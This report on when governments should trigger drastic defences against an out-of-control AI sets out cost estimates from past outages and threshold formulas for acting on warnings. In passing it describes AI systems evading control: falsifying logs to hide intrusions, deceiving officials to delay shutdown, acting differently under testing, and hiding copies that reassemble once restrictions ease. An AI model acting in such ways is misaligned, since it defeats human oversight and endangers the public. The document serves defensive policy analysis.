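# When to trigger drastic defensive actions: evidence thresholds, false alarms and the authority to act

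## What the drastic actions are and how the decision can go wrong

A drastic defensive action is a protective measure that harms a whole society even when it works. Examples include switching off a country's AI data centres, cutting the Internet or the electricity grid, and ordering everybody to stay indoors. A government would take such a step only against a threat that could do still more harm, and it would usually have to decide before anyone could be certain that the threat was real. Nuclear warning officers, disaster managers and the utilities that cut power to prevent wildfires have faced versions of this problem for years. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that members of the US Congress introduced several bills on stopping AI systems in an emergency between July and September 2026.

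The threats in question are an AI system out of control, a cyberattack that spreads from machine to machine, and an engineered pathogen, which is a germ altered to be more dangerous. Loss of control is the least familiar of these, and definitions vary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and includes risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that resists a shutdown command in a laboratory might meet the European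 definition, but not the stricter one if its operators can easily cut its power. The stricter definition is more useful for deciding on drastic action, because a failure that an operator can end with one command gives no reason to shut down anything else.

### The actions

A compute shutdown turns off AI systems, or the data centres that run them, on a large scale to stop an AI system that its operators no longer control. The mechanism is usually called a kill switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that it can be as narrow as disconnecting one chip or as broad as disconnecting a data centre. Disconnecting a data centre also stops any other computing in the building, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends against housing AI chips alongside other important computing. According to *Technical Requirements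 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutdown is fairly straightforward while the system stays inside data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

An Internet cut severs the links between networks, so that a harmful program can't copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. It could be used against a fast-spreading cyberattack or an AI out of control. Vermeer's (2025) paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways to cut the Internet worldwide: withdrawing the routes that the largest network operators announce to one another, shutting down the servers at the root of the domain-name system, and physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables. Each leaves gaps. For instance, software can use numerical addresses without domain names, and traffic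 can bypass a missing exchange point through private links and satellites. Even a successful cut would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the Internet.

A grid cut shuts off electricity to a data centre, a city or a region, and is meant to stop an AI system when the operator of its hardware can't or won't switch it off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) place it last in a sequence of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. They also consider it a weak backstop because, in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

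Mass sheltering means ordering a whole population to stay indoors, usually at home. Against an engineered pathogen, it removes the contacts through which infection spreads. Many governments ordered partial versions against COVID-19 in 2020. Unlike the other measures, which act on machines, mass sheltering depends on millions of households complying and on enough people still going to work to keep food, water and power supplied.

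The most extreme option is a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. A warhead detonated high above the ground produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer considers it as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival, and he doubts that it would be viable even then. Each burst would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take some 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may weaken it the most. Without prior communication, the detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

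### Why such blunt measures appeal

Most defences require somebody to know how the attack works. A software patch closes a particular flaw, and a vaccine fits a particular pathogen. A very capable AI might find a method of attack that no human has thought of, so nobody could have a patch ready. But it would still need computers, communication networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher calls these survival dependencies, along with robots and factories. He says an AI operating at global scale needs all five, although some of them alone could keep it going locally. Similarly, a pathogen that passes between people needs people to meet, however novel its genes are.

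These defences also don't require knowing who the attacker is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about infrastructure that could withstand attack by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Such infrastructure would protect against both an AI pursuing its own goals and an obedient AI used by a rogue state or by a company trying to seize power.

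A measure that doesn't depend on identifying the attacker is appealing, but it can't spare the hospitals, water suppliers and food distributors that rely on the same electricity and networks as the AI. Gruetzemacher accepts that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, and says that this is why collateral damage is a concern.

A compute shutdown also wouldn't work against every threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the case for a simple off switch rests on assumptions that may not hold: that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that it is confined to parts they can reach, and that interrupting it won't create a greater hazard. Switching off the original system also doesn't undo what others have already done with its output. If an AI had helped someone make a pathogen and that person had released it, a shutdown would do nothing for the people already infected.

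### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a warning, or an action taken in response to one, when there is no real threat. A missed alarm is a failure to warn or act when the threat is real.

A household smoke detector that sounds above a fixed level of smoke can raise a false alarm or miss a real fire. A blazing sofa gives off a lot of smoke, but burnt toast and a cable that has just begun to smoulder both give off only a little. If the manufacturer sets the level low enough to catch the cable, the toast will also set off the alarm. With a level high enough to avoid that, the detector will miss the cable. Moving the level only exchanges one error for the other, because the toast and the cable produce the same reading. To reduce both errors, the manufacturer needs a better detector, such as one that also measures carbon monoxide, which smouldering material gives off in much larger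 amounts than toast.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which is how often the threat occurs in a given period. Suppose a house has one fire in a hundred years, and its detector catches every fire but also sounds for toast once a month. Over the century it will sound 1,201 times, only one of them for a fire. Anyone who concludes from the alarm that the house is burning will be wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time.

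People put up with false smoke alarms because each one takes a minute to deal with, while a missed fire may kill them, so it makes sense to set the alarm to be sensitive. A sensitive trigger is much harder to justify when the response is itself a disaster. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that an AI kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards, and he was speaking only of businesses losing access to a model. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for the widest shutdowns of critical infrastructure because of the damage a false positive would do.

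The base rate of loss of control is unknown and may well be changing. There is no record of cases to count, as fire services can count house fires, and the research doesn't supply a substitute. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-copying by an AI. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which they stress describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Evidence for deception was the broadest, the two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions, and no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. The systems studied date from mid-2025 at the latest, well before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform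 Hugging Face in July 2026. Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence about those systems doesn't show that the risk from more capable ones is low.

Even when the threat is real, a drastic action can leave everyone worse off. Vermeer's objection to the electromagnetic pulse applies to some degree to every action on the list. If the AI survives on shielded machines or restores itself from backups, people will have crippled the computing, communications and power they needed to fight it.

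### From signal to stand-down

The decision to take drastic action can go wrong at any of its five steps: signal, assessment, authorization, execution and stand-down.

The signal is the first evidence of trouble, such as an alert from a monitoring system or a cluster of unusual hospital admissions, and it may never arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave no obvious moment for an alarm. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while giving its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then, so clean test results offer limited reassurance.

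Assessment means judging whether the threat behind a signal is real, what is causing it and how far it could go. Good assessment can stop a false alarm, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Assessment can also go wrong by blaming a real attack on the wrong culprit. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, faced with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Officials who mistook the agents for a foreign government's hackers might retaliate against that government and leave the agents running.

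Authorization is the step where someone with the power to order the action does so. The most likely failure at this step is probably delay. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials could still be arguing over whether a case qualifies while it gets worse. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI system could prolong the argument by deceiving or persuading the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. An order that comes too late counts as a missed alarm, even if the warning was good.

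Execution, or carrying out the order, can fail if officials don't know whom to contact. Feldgoise and colleagues point out to policymakers that the company controlling a given switch may not be the one that built or owns the AI, so officials have to find out which company it is and how to reach it. There may also be many switches, because powerful AI systems run across multiple computers. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." OpenAI told Axios that its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This would combine assessment, authorization and execution into one automatic step, which would save time but remove the person who might have recognised a false alarm.

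Stand-down is the decision to end the action and restore service. If officials stand down too early, the danger returns at nearly its old size, because containing an AI system doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing and then reassembles the AI. But every extra day without power or networks adds to the damage, and if the alarm was false, all of that damage is unnecessary.

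Anyone who designs a trigger for one of these actions has to decide before an emergency how sure to be that the threat is real, what evidence to rely on, and who can order the action.

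## What a false alarm would cost, action by action

Nobody has yet shut down a rich country's data centres, Internet or power grid to stop an AI system or a cyberattack, so estimates of what a false alarm would cost have to come from accidents and smaller versions of each action, such as faulty software updates, blackouts and pandemic stay-at-home orders.

The figures vary in quality. Investigators can count the hospitals that lost a computer system, or the people who died of carbon monoxide from a portable generator. Statisticians can also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number for the time of year, including those no doctor linked to the event. Almost all the money figures come from estimating a loss per hour or per company and multiplying. Applying any of these figures to a whole country is an extrapolation, which makes the errors larger.

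Gruetzemacher lists the infrastructure an AI depends on in rough order of the collateral damage that shutting down each part would cause. From least damage to most, the order is data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

### A compute shutdown

The closest thing to a sudden loss of computing across many industries happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, according to TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026*. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand, so some organisations were down for days.

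Five days after the crash, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, modelled the loss from its monitoring of technology services, not from company accounts. The estimate excludes smaller firms, public bodies and foreign companies. Losses varied widely by industry. Airlines lost an average of $143 million each and manufacturers $6 million, while health care and banking together bore 57 percent of the loss but earned only 20 percent of the revenue. A compute shutdown would probably fall hardest on the same industries, because they can't stockpile their services to sell later.

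*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on hospitals. The researchers were already scanning the Internet addresses of US hospitals every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see which systems stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 lost at least one service. The researchers worked out what 1,098 of the failed services were for, and classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. About 58 percent of the hospital services recovered within six hours, and about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

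The scan detected outages, which don't show whether patients were hurt. A hospital whose records system didn't answer may have had a workaround inside the building. There is a little evidence on deaths from an earlier attack, the WannaCry ransomware, which struck the British health service in 2017. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients, yet *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* reports no increase in mortality, though it describes mortality as a crude measure of harm to patients. A short computing outage may well kill people, but too few to stand out from a hospital system's ordinary death rate. A national shutdown would also leave no unaffected hospitals to receive the diverted ambulances.

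Cloud outages resemble a compute shutdown more closely because they take away data centres rather than desktop computers. On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, tried to update the same data at the same time. This broke the internal directory that the company's computers in its Northern Virginia region use to find one another. Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025) reported that hundreds of companies were disrupted, and the analytics firm CyberCube, cited in Actuarial Review, estimated that more than 70,000 organisations were affected.

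Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) puts the modelled loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes and a patchier one of 7.5 hours. Spread evenly over those roughly ten hours, the loss is about $50 million to $65 million an hour for one region of one provider.

Insured losses are easily confused with direct losses, as happened with CyberCube's estimate for the same outage. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reports that insurers would have to pay between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the bottom of that range. International Business Times' *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* presents the same range as direct losses, which would be much larger than insured losses. For the CrowdStrike crash, Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more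 than 10 to 20 percent of the loss.

An outage disrupted Microsoft's email and meeting services for more than 12 hours on 12 November 2026. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of late prescriptions and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million. If insurers covered the same share as in the CrowdStrike crash, the full loss would be between $1.5 billion and $5 billion. That range is compatible with CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026), which puts US losses from this and other recent outages above $6 billion.

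Industry surveys offer a simpler figure, which is what an hour of downtime costs one company. The software firm Splunk puts it at about $900,000 (Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*), and its competitor New Relic puts it at $1.85 million for a serious outage (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Both firms sell tools for preventing outages. Multiplying their averages by the number of companies in a country would also count some losses that cost society almost nothing, such as when a customer who can't order from one shop orders from another.

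That substitution is the main reason past outages understate the cost of a compute shutdown. In October 2025, customers could go to firms that used other providers, and engineers could repair the fault while the rest of the Internet was running. An order covering all providers would remove both advantages. But unlike an accidental outage, a planned shutdown could spare hospitals and give operators time to save their work.

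How much computing the order covers matters at least as much as how long it lasts. An order covering only AI chips would leave hospital records and card payments running, except where they depend on an AI service. No outage has stopped AI services at every provider while other computing kept running, so the damage this narrower order would do is nearly unknown. That damage also grows every year as companies hand more work to AI systems.

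### An Internet cut

Governments cut their citizens' Internet often enough that economists have standard ways to estimate the cost. According to International Business Times, government shutdowns in 28 countries cost the world economy $19.7 billion in 2025. They lasted more than 120,000 hours, so the average was about $164,000 an hour, or $4 million a day. That average greatly understates the cost of a complete cut in a rich country, because many government shutdowns affect only one province or a few messaging apps, and many happen in poor countries.

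Two published methods give estimates of the daily cost of a nationwide Internet shutdown in the United States that differ about tenfold. Darrell West's 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, takes the Internet economy's share of a country's output during the shutdown and adds an allowance for knock-on effects. The United States produces about $85 billion of goods and services a day, and official statisticians attribute about a tenth of that to the digital economy, so the loss would be roughly $8.5 billion a day before any knock-on effects. A 2016 Deloitte study for Facebook instead estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, which comes to about $0.8 billion a day for the 340 million people in the United States.

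The two methods give estimates that differ tenfold for the same country, and the true cost could be higher than both. Counting only the digital tenth of the economy leaves out losses in the other nine-tenths, which include supermarkets that can't accept cards or reorder stock. Both methods also treat a week without the Internet as seven separate days, which leaves out any losses that build up as the outage continues.

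A government might do most of this damage without achieving a complete cut. Vermeer examined measures with worldwide reach that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, leaving out local ones such as cutting power to a data centre. He assumed that the AI had spread or was about to spread around the globe, and that authorities had already established that it was a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. His study therefore doesn't estimate the damage from a false alarm, but it shows that the benefit would be doubtful even if the alarm were true.

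If all the largest network operators, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole Internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would have to control almost all of them at the same time, but most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list. Monitoring systems would detect the withdrawals and probably begin to reverse them automatically. A very capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

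The domain-name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to disable. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. The other three are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, the shutdown would hurt people more than the AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

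Physically disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in any useful time. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. He thinks this would seriously hamper an AI's spread but not stop it. The same loss of capacity would hit banks, emergency services and the control systems of factories and utilities.

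Restoring withdrawn routes can take minutes if the operators can still reach their equipment. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes and was offline for about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the remote access they would normally use to fix it. Repairing a severed undersea cable usually takes a specialised ship and several weeks.

### A grid cut

Blackouts provide the clearest evidence that a shutdown can kill. On 14 August 2003, a cascade of failures cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Most had power again within two days, but some parts of the United States went without it for four. The official US–Canadian task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

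Officials initially linked only a handful of deaths to the blackout. In *Lights Out* (2012), G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared New York City's daily deaths with the number expected for the season and the weather. They found a rise of 28 percent, or about 90 additional deaths. Some were accidents, but most were from disease, and people at the bedside would not necessarily have connected those to the blackout.

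The Texas blackout of February 2021 is an even closer parallel, because the grid operator ordered it. Extreme cold had disabled power stations and gas supplies, and the operator told utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm and its consequences, most of them from cold. BuzzFeed News used excess mortality to estimate about 700 deaths, with a range of roughly 430 to 980.

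The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in economic damage. The death counts and damage estimates both include harm the freeze would have caused anyway, such as burst pipes and car crashes on ice, so they are a rough upper limit on the harm from the blackout itself. The same power cut on a mild April day would have killed far fewer people.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Operators had restored power to the transmission network in Portugal by about midnight and in Spain by 4 a.m. the next day. Within days, Spain's main employers' federation estimated a loss of €1.6 billion, around 0.1 percent of the country's annual output. It based this figure on a quick calculation from national output rather than a survey of firms. The press attributed about eight deaths to the blackout, including some people who had inhaled fumes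 from a generator.

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems normally draw it from the grid. In a process called a black start, engineers begin with a few stations that can start alone, typically hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines. They use power from these stations to energise a line to a larger station, and then connect customers in small blocks, keeping generation and demand almost equal at every step. If they connect too many customers at once, the frequency falls and the new system shuts down again. Refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours make this harder, because they all start together and draw more power than usual.

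The result is several separate islands of working grid. Before joining two of them, operators have to match their frequency, voltage and timing. France and Morocco helped Spain by supplying power across the border. A country whose neighbours had shut down their grids in response to the same alarm would have to restart its grid using only its own black-start stations. Its engineers would also need working telephones and data links, so cutting the Internet and the grid together would make both harder to restore.

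If a government disconnects only some customers, as Texas did, and the rest of the grid keeps running, it can restore their power much faster than it could after a total blackout. In a false alarm, that could mean an outage of hours rather than days.

### The electromagnetic pulse

Unlike the actions described so far, a high-altitude nuclear explosion would not leave most of the equipment intact. Vermeer names four conditions that would have to hold before using the explosion's electromagnetic pulse against an AI made sense. The first is that the pulse would disable enough equipment. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But buildings, surge protectors and the orientation of cables all change what reaches a circuit. A metal-clad building without windows, for example, cuts the field to a tenth. Vermeer sees no practical way to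 find out whether a pulse would disable enough equipment without setting one off.

Enough suitable warheads and missiles would also have to be available. The figure of 50 to 100 detonations for the contiguous United States is based on bursts at an altitude below 100 kilometres and a field of at least three-quarters of the maximum. Covering just a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much.

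The third condition is that the pulse would do more damage to the AI than to people's ability to fight it, and the fourth is that other nuclear powers wouldn't retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for a worldwide strike.

He puts no figure on the damage, and any figure would be speculative. If the alarm were false, though, the second and third conditions would no longer matter, while the danger of retaliation would remain. A mistaken pulse could start a nuclear war over an AI that had never escaped. Even without a war, the slower part of the pulse could wreck large power transformers, which manufacturers build to order and can take two years or more to deliver.

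Vermeer also considers using other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across the world's computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would try to find and delete it. He rates these as more likely to work than the pulse or an Internet cut, but highly speculative. They would do less damage to physical infrastructure. A false alarm could still do serious harm, because the vermin would keep using up the world's processing power even if there were no rogue AI. He treats a built-in kill switch for them as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and exploit it.

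He concludes from this that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had already spread worldwide. He wants governments to plan and coordinate beforehand so that they could rely on rapid local and national measures instead of a single global one, and he stresses preventing the situation altogether. His doubt about existing tools weakens the case for triggering the widest actions, which would do the most damage in a false alarm and might not work in a real emergency.

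### Mass sheltering

The 2020 pandemic produced plenty of data on stay-at-home orders, but the data are hard to interpret. British output in April 2020, the first full month of lockdown, was about a quarter lower than in February. A fall of that size in the United States would cost around $21 billion a day.

The virus caused part of that fall, since many people would have stayed at home without any order. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of the orders from that of voluntary caution by comparing American shops and restaurants in neighbouring places with different rules. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them.

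This doesn't show that a sheltering order would be cheap in a false alarm. In 2020 people were afraid of a real disease, whereas after a mistaken order the government's own announcement would cause the fear. Most of the fall in activity would be a cost of the alarm until officials withdrew the warning and people believed the withdrawal, so the larger figure is safer to plan with.

Sheltering also harms people who need medical care. In the ten weeks after the United States declared a national emergency, emergency-department visits fell by 23 percent for heart attacks and 20 percent for strokes, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The number of people having them probably did not fall that much, so some patients evidently stayed at home with conditions that can be fatal if treatment is delayed by hours. Nobody can say how many would have stayed at home for fear of infection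 even if they had not been told to shelter.

Evacuating people can do more harm than keeping them indoors. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, more than 150,000 people left the area. The prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, a category that includes deaths from exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide but excludes those caused directly by the earthquake and tsunami. Not all of them resulted from the evacuation order, but they far outnumber the one death the Japanese government has attributed to radiation.

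Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed the residents of five nursing homes near the Fukushima plant. Their risk of dying was about 2.7 times as high after the evacuation as before it. The increase varied widely between homes, and at least one had no increase. The researchers linked these differences to the care residents received during and after the move. The hazard at Fukushima was real, but frail people would have died in the same way if the reactors had been sound. An order to shelter avoids the journey, but it still endangers residents if nurses and carers also obey it and stay at home.

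### How the cost grows with time

Few of these costs rise in proportion to the length of an outage. In the first hour people mostly postpone things, and hospitals have generators and paper forms. After a day some of those reserves run low. After a week, the lack of fuel deliveries, wages and medicines begins to matter more than the original outage. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals that fall back on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million each. A false alarm might be shorter because there is no intruder to clean up after, unless officials insisted on inspecting every machine before allowing it to restart.

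Sheltering is a partial exception, because people adapt to it. During England's second lockdown in November 2020, British output fell by less than 3 percent from the month before. The rules were looser than in the first lockdown, and firms had learned to work remotely. Firms could not adapt this way if the Internet were cut off.

The table below collects the estimates. Those marked "extrapolated" are for the United States and scale a daily loss by duration, so they are probably too high for an hour and too low for a week without computing or the Internet.

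| Action | One hour | One day | One week | Reversibility | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shutdown, whole data centres | $50–65 million for one cloud region (modelled) | $0.5–0.65 billion for one region (modelled); about $8.5 billion if the digital tenth of the economy stopped (extrapolated) | About $60 billion (extrapolated) | Hours to days if machines are undamaged | Deaths, and how many services have a working fallback |
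| Internet cut | $33–350 million (extrapolated) | $0.8–8.5 billion (extrapolated) | $6–60 billion (extrapolated) | Minutes to hours for routes, weeks for cables | Losses outside the digital economy |
| Grid cut, one region | No good estimate | €1.6 billion in Spain for less than a day; $4–10 billion in the US Northeast for up to four days, with about 90 excess deaths in New York City | $80–130 billion and some 250 to 700 deaths in Texas, from several days of cuts and the storm together | Hours if the grid stays alive, a day or more after a collapse | Weather, and whether neighbours can help |
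| Mass sheltering | Mostly made up later | About $21 billion (extrapolated) | About $150 billion (extrapolated) | Immediate in law, slower in behaviour | Fear, and deaths from missed care |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damage is immediate | No estimate | No estimate | Months to years | Equipment failure and nuclear retaliation |

Preparation could lower several of these figures. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power before any emergency, partly because officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. These measures would also reduce the harm from a shutdown ordered on a false alarm.

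## How sure one must be before acting

Drastic action is justified when a threat is probable enough that acting would do less expected harm (the average over many situations of the same kind) than not acting. The probability above which this is true is the action threshold. It depends on how much harm the action itself would do, how much harm the threat would do and how much of that harm the action would prevent.

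### The formula

Let p be the probability that the threat is real and L the loss if nobody does anything. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of p × L. The action has a cost, C, which people pay whether or not the threat is real. If it is real, the action averts a share of the loss, e, and the rest still happens. The expected loss from acting is therefore C + p × (1 − e) × L, which is smaller than p × L whenever

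p × e × L > C.

The threshold for p is C / (e × L).

Suppose a national compute shutdown would kill 10,000 people, an out-of-control AI would kill 100 million, and the shutdown would prevent half of those 100 million deaths. All three numbers are invented. The shutdown figure is well above the death toll of the Texas blackout, which covered one region for a few days. The threshold probability for ordering the shutdown is 10,000 / (0.5 × 100 million), which is 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000.

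An official who ordered a shutdown in 5,000 such situations would be wrong about 4,999 times. The 5,000 shutdowns would kill 50 million people in total, and the one that met a real threat would save the same number. With these numbers, a rule of acting only when the threat is more likely than not would require a probability 2,500 times too high.

Weather forecasters have used a simpler version of this formula, the cost-loss model, since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C to avoid a loss of L from bad weather, such as ice on a road. The user should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds C / L. Richardson cites a study that put this ratio at 0.125 for winter road gritting, so a road authority should send out the gritters when the chance of ice is above 12.5 percent. He assumes that protection always works completely,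 which is the same as setting e to 1, but nobody can assume that about a compute shutdown.

The model also gives a reason for a monitoring system to report a probability and not just sound an alarm. A yes-or-no forecast has a built-in threshold that suits some users and not others. In one set of rain forecasts that Richardson examined, the yes-or-no version was worthless to anyone whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. When the forecasters gave probabilities instead, each user could apply their own threshold, and everyone gained more.

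Richardson points out that the model assumes the user can express every consequence as a number and cares only about the long-run average. A road authority makes the decision every winter night, so its good and bad luck even out. But a government might only once have to decide whether to shut down its data centres, and it could reasonably care about more than the average.

### How strong a warning must be

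The threshold applies to the probability that the threat is real after a warning arrives. That probability depends on the base rate and on the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the threat is real than if it is not. The calculation is easiest in odds, because the odds after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the threat in the example has a one-in-a-million chance of arising in any given week. The odds before a warning are then 1 to 999,999, and the threshold of 0.02 percent is odds of 1 to 4,999. To reach the threshold, a warning needs a likelihood ratio of about 200, meaning that it multiplies the odds by that amount.

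With b for the base rate, the general form is

required likelihood ratio = (1 − b) / b × C / (e × L − C).

The first part is the odds, before the warning, that the threat is not real. The second is the harm from a needless action divided by the net benefit of a justified one.

This result comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the Second World War. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) credit the formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and apply it to medical tests, aircraft inspection and predictions of violence. The formula shows where to set the cut-off when a real threat and a harmless cause can produce the same reading, as the smouldering cable and the burnt toast do in a smoke detector.

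Suppose the AI detector catches 90 percent of real threats and its warnings have a likelihood ratio of exactly 200. In a week without a threat, the chance of a warning is 0.9 / 200, or 0.45 percent. That works out to one needless shutdown every 222 weeks on average, or about every four years.

A detector that only just reaches the required likelihood ratio causes as many deaths on average as it prevents. Each week it has a 0.0045 chance of triggering a needless shutdown, which would kill 10,000 people, so needless shutdowns kill an average of 45 people a week. The threat has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each week, the detector has a 90 percent chance of catching it, and the shutdown would then save 50 million people, so the detector also saves an average of 45 people a week. If it caught the same share of threats with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, needless shutdowns would kill an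 average of 4.5 people a week and the detector would still save 45.

Over a century, the detector with a ratio of 200 would cause about 23 needless shutdowns and some 234,000 deaths, with only about a 0.5 percent chance that the threat appeared at all. Deaths caused and prevented balance on average because of the rare society that the detector saves, but almost every society that installed it would suffer these deaths and gain nothing.

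A designer also has to apply the required ratio to the weakest reading that will trigger the action, not to the average of all the readings that do. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 percent finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2 percent raises those figures to 95 and 50. Taken together, the positive results at the lower cut-off have a likelihood ratio of 95 / 50, or 1.9. But the additional ones catch 15 percent of cancers and alarm 30 percent of healthy women, so their ratio is only 0.5. Lowering the cut-off might still be right, since a missed cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary test, but the average of 1.9 doesn't show whether it is. In the same way, a very strong kind of AI warning could raise the average enough to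 hide a weak kind that should never trigger a shutdown.

Setting the threshold still requires a choice about values. Scurich (2022), writing about aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between false alarms and missed threats an inherently subjective value judgment. Signal detection theory takes that judgment as an input and combines it with the base rate and the quality of the evidence. For a compute shutdown, somebody has to decide whether to accept 10,000 certain deaths for a small chance of saving 50 million people, and whether lost income should be measured on the same scale as lost lives.

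### What happens when the inputs change

The table keeps L at 100 million deaths and the base rate at one in a million per week. The last column gives the rate of needless actions at which a detector that catches 90 percent of real threats would break even.

| Cost of the action, C | Share of the loss averted, e | Action threshold | Required likelihood ratio | Needless actions at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
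| 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.002% | 20 | one every 5 months |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.02% | 200 | one every 4 years |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.2% | 2,000 | one every 43 years |
| 1 million deaths | 0.5 | 2% | about 20,000 | one every 430 years |
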